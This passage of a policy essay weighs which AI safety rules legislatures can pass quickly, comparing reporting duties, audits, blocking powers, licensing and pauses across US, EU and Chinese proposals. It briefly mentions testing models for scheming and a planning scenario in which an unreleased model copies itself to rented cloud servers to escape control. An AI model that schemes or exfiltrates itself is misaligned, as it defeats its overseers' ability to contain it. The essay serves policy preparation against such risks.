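It matters how people present such an estimate. Hubinger is informed and labelled his estimate as an opinion, so calling it hype would be unfair. A politician or headline writer who turns it into "AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone" presents that opinion as a finding, though nobody has established this. Someone who privately thinks the risk is tiny but tells the public there is none also presents an opinion as a fact.

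## Which rules can safely be made quickly?

Some rules are worth passing even if the loudest warnings about AI are hype, because they impose little burden and lawmakers can repeal them. Others would do serious damage if lawmakers had misjudged the danger. Four properties help distinguish the two kinds: how long a rule takes to start working, how much of a burden it is if the catastrophic risk is unreal, how easily lawmakers can undo it, and how much it helps against harms AI already causes.

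### Six measures compared

The entries below are rough judgements, and the times run from the day a law passes.

| Measure | Time until it works | Cost if the catastrophic risk is unreal | Ease of reversal | Benefit for present harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 3–12 months | Low | Easy | High, if it covers injuries to users |
| Whistleblower protection | Weeks or months | Very low | Easy | High |
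| Outside audits | 1–2 years | Moderate | Fairly easy | Moderate |
| Power to block a model | Months to set up, days to use | Low if officials use it sparingly, high if they abuse it | An order is easy to lift, but the power is hard to take back | Low |
| Licensing | 2 years or more | High | Hard | Moderate |
| Training pause | Weeks at home, years abroad | Very high | Easy to end, but nobody gets the time back | Low |

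*Incident reporting* rules can be made quickly because companies mostly have to tell officials what they already know. If the catastrophic risks turn out not to be real, the companies will have wasted some staff time. Legislators will probably define "incident" badly at first, but they can amend the definition after seeing the first reports. The rules will help much with present harms only if legislators explicitly include those harms, since a duty designed around catastrophes would not cover a case in which a chatbot encouraged a teenager to self-harm.

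*Whistleblower protection* can be enacted even faster, because it needs no new agency or technical standard. It may lead to some leaked trade secrets and unfounded complaints. The families suing OpenAI allege that it released GPT-4o despite internal warnings, and an employee with legal protection could have taken such warnings to a regulator.

A legislature can require *outside audits* quickly, but somebody has to carry them out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before any frontier release. CAISI could not block a model, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline, so the proposal would ensure testing before release only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to keep up. The institute suggests that a government team might start sooner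 than a new industry of private auditors, because there are only about five frontier developers. If the danger turns out not to be real, the audits will have cost money and perhaps delayed some products by a few weeks.

The risk of a *power to block a model* depends on who holds it. The US government has already improvised one through an export ban, which made Anthropic halt access to two models from 12 June until 1 July 2026, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Officials have since lifted the ban, but a government that can block a company's main product can also threaten to do so for political reasons. The power does little about present harms, since few of them would justify withdrawing a whole model.

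*Licensing* means that a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes close, because it would make developers submit their largest models to the Department of Energy before selling them. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the department would have 90 days to start testing for dangers that include "scheming behavior". That looks optimistic, because researchers are still working out how to test for scheming. If the danger isn't real, licensing would delay every new model needlessly. It would also be hard to repeal, because companies that already hold licences will defend a system that keeps competitors out. Licensing could help with present harms if licences carried conditions such as protections for children.

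A *training pause* needs only a short statute, and American companies could obey it within weeks. Extending it to China would take a treaty and inspectors. Irreplaceable, a group that launched a campaign for a halt in December 2026, told AP that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good laws. That is a sensible use for a short pause with a fixed end. But an open-ended pause could delay medical and economic progress by years, and it would leave today's chatbots on sale.

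So lawmakers can safely pass reporting duties and whistleblower protection quickly, and they can require audits now if they accept that the early ones will be limited. A blocking power needs careful drafting. Licensing and an open-ended pause are poor choices for fast legislation unless the evidence of danger is already strong.

### What 24 experts thought

Some experts would place audits lower. For the RAND study *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy to assess 11 categories of measure. In three online Delphi rounds in January and February 2025, the panel judged how desirable and feasible each category was as a way to get developers to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

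The experts considered most categories uncertain on both counts, and by the third round they had become more sceptical about feasibility. The two they thought most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors ranked lowest. The experts also thought Congress unlikely to pass comprehensive measures within five to ten years, so Romanosky and colleagues recommend steps that don't need the federal government, such as disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws.

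The study supports ranking disclosure high in the table. Its assessment of audits is harder to use, because a measure can score badly on feasibility just for being something Congress won't pass. The panel met as Trump was returning to office, more than a year before the Hugging Face break-in and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, so its political forecasts may be out of date. The experts also had no results to draw on, since nobody has measured whether any of these 11 categories makes an AI catastrophe less likely.

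Voluntary standards have fared poorly since then. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that 20 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and that eight had failed to do so. They add that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. The company cited the difficulty of acting alone, which is a reason for a law that also covers its rivals.

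### What legislatures have managed

American states can legislate quickly. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number, and enacted almost 150. It also warns that the label "AI legislation" covers everything from deepfakes to rogue systems, so the total shows little about catastrophic risk.

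The two state laws that matter most here concentrate on disclosure:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duty | Large developers publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks | Nearly identical |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
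| Largest penalty | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations |

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. It passed a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and it omits that bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that Anthropic backed SB 53, arguing that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

An opinion piece in The Progressive argues that California requires companies to report a catastrophe but gives no public body the power to respond. This is a real gap, although the piece leaves out the 24-hour reporting deadline for the most urgent cases. A report can still prompt action under other powers, and the state is better placed to act if it hears of an accident within a day rather than waiting for press reports.

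An amendment to the European Union's AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, banned "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people, and AI-generated sexual abuse material involving children. The ban began to apply on 2 December. The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that July. Nudification is a demonstrated harm, lawmakers can describe the banned product in a sentence, and almost nothing of value is lost by banning it. The high-risk duties depend on detailed technical standards, many of which were not ready. Europe's experience suggests that even a substantive rule can be made quickly if it is narrow and the harm is plain, but that passing a broad law early does not guarantee early protection.

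### The federal proposals

Washington has no equivalent law, only a voluntary accord and several competing drafts.

The accord, which Trump and the companies signed on 29 September, calls for four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor and a committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties, and it does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as the company's signatory, while AP named Sam Altman.

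The drafts differ most on what would allow the government to stop a model:

| Proposal | Ground for stopping a model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| September accord | None | The companies |
| FRONTIER Act (House) | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | The commerce secretary |
| Senate draft | The government considers the model unsafe | The government, with a right to challenge in court |
| Anthropic's draft | A disaster that is foreseeable and close, with losses above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
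| Amodei's November plan | The model's abilities pass a set threshold without matching safeguards | Not yet specified |

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the summer of 2026. It would require audits and let the Commerce Department license the auditors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders covering a company's development and internal use of a model as well as its release, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

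The Senate draft centres on a "duty of care", which would oblige developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks (Reuters, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The commerce secretary could also demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors, though Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable" (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). The vague wording can be useful, because courts can raise the standard without a new law as safety methods improve. Until a few cases have gone to court, however, developers have to guess what it means. The negotiators had published no text when Stan (2026) wrote about the draft in mid-September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

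Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, would apply to the largest developers and cover only dangers from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the incidents disclosed so far have caused neither $1 billion in damage nor widespread deaths. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the companies could pay those evaluators directly, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

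Amodei's plan of 30 November goes further than his company's draft. It would require risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, place independent evaluators inside the companies, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)). If a developer produced such a model every six months, the wait would keep its newest model out of that work for a third to half of the time. That is a lot to give up if the danger isn't real. The plan also links the pace of development to progress on safeguards, which is the ground the table gives for blocking a model (InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026)). Amodei still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable".

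In early December, none of this was close to becoming law. AP found no consensus on which ideas would make it into a final bill or on whether federal rules should override state rules. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and add audits of AI that helps build new AI, and might go ahead without Obernolte.

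Democrats take over in January with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They need 60 senators to get past a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which means winning over 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks that whistleblower protection, incident reporting and "kill switches" (a requirement to be able to shut a model down) might attract majorities that large. At least two of these are also among the safest measures to pass quickly.

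### Could a danger be "imminent" in time?

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would let the government stop a model only when a disaster is imminent. In June, Amodei had wanted the government to be able to block models that pose a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm, without specifying how soon the harm might occur.

The imminence test gives the government only a short period in which it can act. Suppose an evaluator takes the full 72 hours to report a danger, officials take two days to prepare a case, and a judge takes one day to rule, for a total of six days. Suppose also that judges treat a disaster as imminent if they expect it within 30 days. The government can then prevent a disaster only if it learns of the danger between six and 30 days ahead. A botnet that spreads in hours would spread before a judge could rule. A model that helps an amateur make a pathogen might kill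 nobody for a year, so no attack would be imminent on the day the model was released. By the time one was, the amateur would already have the instructions.

OpenAI's Astra models show the difficulty. After the British tests, a judge could easily accept that the models make a billion-dollar cyberattack foreseeable, yet find that no particular attack is imminent.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, wants the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards. His post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* replies to Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino defends the role of the courts because a power to halt a model could be abused, but accepts that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". The worry about abuse is reasonable, and Anthropic's experience with export controls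 gives the company a particular reason to share it, as well as a commercial reason to want the power to be weak.

Two changes would help. One is to treat a danger as imminent when the last chance to prevent it is near, so that the release of a model nobody can recall would count even if the deaths might come a year later. The other is to let the commerce secretary suspend a model for, say, ten days without a judge's approval, after which the order would lapse unless a court extended it. A mistaken or malicious order would then delay a company by ten days. Under the current draft, the test might be met in time if an evaluator catches a reckless release shortly before it happens and a judge interprets "imminent" broadly. It would rarely be met in a fast-moving loss of control, the danger that most worries the draft's supporters.

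### Forty-five days in 2001

The best-known American example of a law made in a hurry is the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers. President George W. Bush signed it on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. The House passed it by 357 votes to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1. House leaders had replaced a version that the Judiciary Committee had approved unanimously, and few members had time to read the new one.

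The national commission that investigated the attacks concluded in 2004 that the provisions on sharing information between intelligence agencies and the police seemed beneficial on balance.

Reviews of the surveillance powers were much less favourable. The Act made it easier for the FBI to issue national security letters, which demand customer records from companies without a judge's approval. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had made about 8,500 such requests in 2000 and about 56,000 in 2004. In a sample of 77 investigation files, 22% contained possible violations that the FBI had not reported. The government also relied on Section 215, which let the FBI obtain business records, to collect data on millions of Americans' phone calls. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, said in 2014 that it knew of no case involving a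 threat to the United States in which this programme had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled the next year that Section 215 had never authorised the programme.

Congress had seen the danger of haste and set 16 of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It briefly extended them twice, then made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It kept renewing the other two, including Section 215, while the public did not know about the phone records. The national security letters had no expiry date.

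The expiry dates eventually helped to change the law. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed the phone programme in 2013. When Section 215 next came up for renewal, in June 2015, its defenders could not get a simple extension through the Senate. It lapsed for a day, and Congress replaced it with a law that ended bulk collection. But an expiry date can also end a rule for reasons unrelated to how well it works. The remaining temporary provisions lapsed in March 2020, and an attempt to revive them failed after Trump threatened a veto.

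An AI law would differ from the Act in many ways. For example, requiring companies to report accidents doesn't threaten anyone's privacy the way secret surveillance did. But the Act is still a useful comparison, because its rules for sharing information with people who needed it held up better than those that gave officials new powers. Expiry dates restrained those powers only once the public knew how officials were using them.

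### Making haste cheaper

How much an *expiry date* helps depends on how often legislators renew the law. Suppose a law expires every three years unless it is renewed. If legislators renew it half the time, it lasts six years on average. Congress kept 14 of 16 PATRIOT Act provisions at their first deadline, and at that rate the law would last 24 years on average. Suppose the law does 10 units of harm a year if the danger is unreal, and 1,000 units of good in total if it is real. To justify the law, the probability of danger must be at least about 3% if the law lasts three years, and about 19% if it lasts 24.

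Legislators can make expiry more than a formality by requiring a public review several months before the deadline, based on the incident reports and the record of every order issued under the law. The expiry date should apply to the most intrusive powers. A reporting duty can safely be permanent, and letting it expire would risk losing the evidence that the review needs.

With *triggers tied to measured abilities*, a strict rule takes effect only when a model passes a defined threshold. As Zhang and colleagues describe, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to define at least one tier of ability that no existing model has reached and to estimate when a model will reach it.

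Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that even with a trigger in place, people may fail to act because they disagree about where the threshold should be or whether a model has crossed it. Developers' published thresholds vary widely, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has passed one. A law can reduce the problem by naming the test and the body that runs it. Thresholds based on a model's size are easier to check than those based on its abilities, but they become outdated. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and changing that number would require a joint resolution of Congress. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would escape the law until Congress acted.

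*Crisis plans drafted in advance* shorten reaction time without restricting anyone today. The Progressive calls for legislation "on the shelf", ready to pass when a political window opens. The risk is that a crisis lets such plans pass with little debate, as happened with parts of the PATRIOT Act that Congress had earlier declined to adopt. It is safer to debate the law now and pass it with emergency powers that stay dormant until a defined event occurs.

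China has gone furthest in treating AI as something to plan for. In February 2025 its national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A government standards committee then issued guidelines that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They follow the four phases that China uses for other disasters:

1. *Prevention and preparedness.* Companies and officials agree on safeguards and lines of communication before anything happens.
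2. *Monitoring and early warning.* Developers watch continuously for signs of trouble.
3. *Response and rescue.* They contain the incident, for instance by cutting off access to a model.
4. *Recovery and reconstruction.* They investigate what went wrong and revise the plan.

China's binding rules mostly concern content and ordinary security. Zhang and colleagues think the structure is sound but unfinished, and recommend adding compulsory tests for catastrophic risks, with safeguards triggered by each result. The system's speed has been tried once, on a small scale. In early 2026, Chinese companies and local governments rushed to adopt OpenClaw, an AI agent that anyone could download, and central regulators quickly restricted its use in state enterprises and government offices. That shows Beijing can move fast against a product it can see, but not that it could contain a model spreading secretly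 across rented computers.

A plan written for one expected disaster may fail in another. Britain ranked pandemic influenza as its leading risk from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations did not allow for people spreading a virus without symptoms, as happened with Covid-19. Mengesha and colleagues therefore suggest testing how well governments could handle a wide range of invented crises. In one, an unreleased AI model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Even if officials disagree about how likely this is, they can ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge and whether anyone has the legal power to shut the computers down.

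Their pilot study covered only 13 of the 65 government abilities they had listed, and no more than two people rated each one, so its findings are tentative. It found that the abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries were useful under most of the strategies a government might choose. In some scenarios of lost control, 12 of the 13 abilities were indispensable, which suggests that a government lacking even one of them might be unable to respond at all. Congress made a modest start in November, when House members of both parties formed an AI caucus meant to help it respond quickly to AI malfunctions, though the caucus has no power to shut anything down.

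### When a weak law blocks a stronger one

Some strong supporters of regulation oppose passing a modest law quickly because they fear it would use up the political will for a better one or bar states from passing their own.

The second fear is well founded, because both the Senate draft and Anthropic's would override some state AI laws. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's draft would override important state rules in exchange for transparency and little enforcement, and doubts it would make people safer than no federal law. He quotes the legal researcher Charlie Bullock, who views the draft more favourably and thinks its provisions on auditors' access to information improve on the FRONTIER Act's. But Bullock agrees that the draft is weaker than the Act on emergency shutdowns, and thinks new bills should go further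 than the Act because political momentum has since shifted towards safety.

Cimino answers that some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass an AI law that puts no limit on state or federal regulation. Technology groups also complain that complying with different rules in each state is expensive. Both points carry some weight for paperwork, where one federal form could replace several, but much less for the strictness of safety rules, since a company that meets the toughest state's standard will usually satisfy the others.

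Early laws can also hold back later ones without legally overriding them. The thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people in Anthropic's draft came from existing Californian law, as Cimino says. Legislators had settled on them before the Hugging Face break-in, which fell far below both. Yet a federal draft used the same thresholds months after the break-in, presumably because they were already accepted.

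California's record is more encouraging. SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047, but three months later New York copied SB 53's structure and set a higher maximum penalty. Amodei described early transparency laws as a way to keep options open and prepare for a faster reaction, and said in June that they were no longer enough. So far these laws seem to have served as a first step, at least where nobody had barred further legislation.

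The remedy is for federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Amodei now says that a federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him with approval. Trahan's revised bill would override only weaker state laws. That would leave California and New York free to impose stricter rules if a hasty federal law turned out to be too weak. Without such a clause, a quick law could be worse than a slow one even if every duty in it were sensible.
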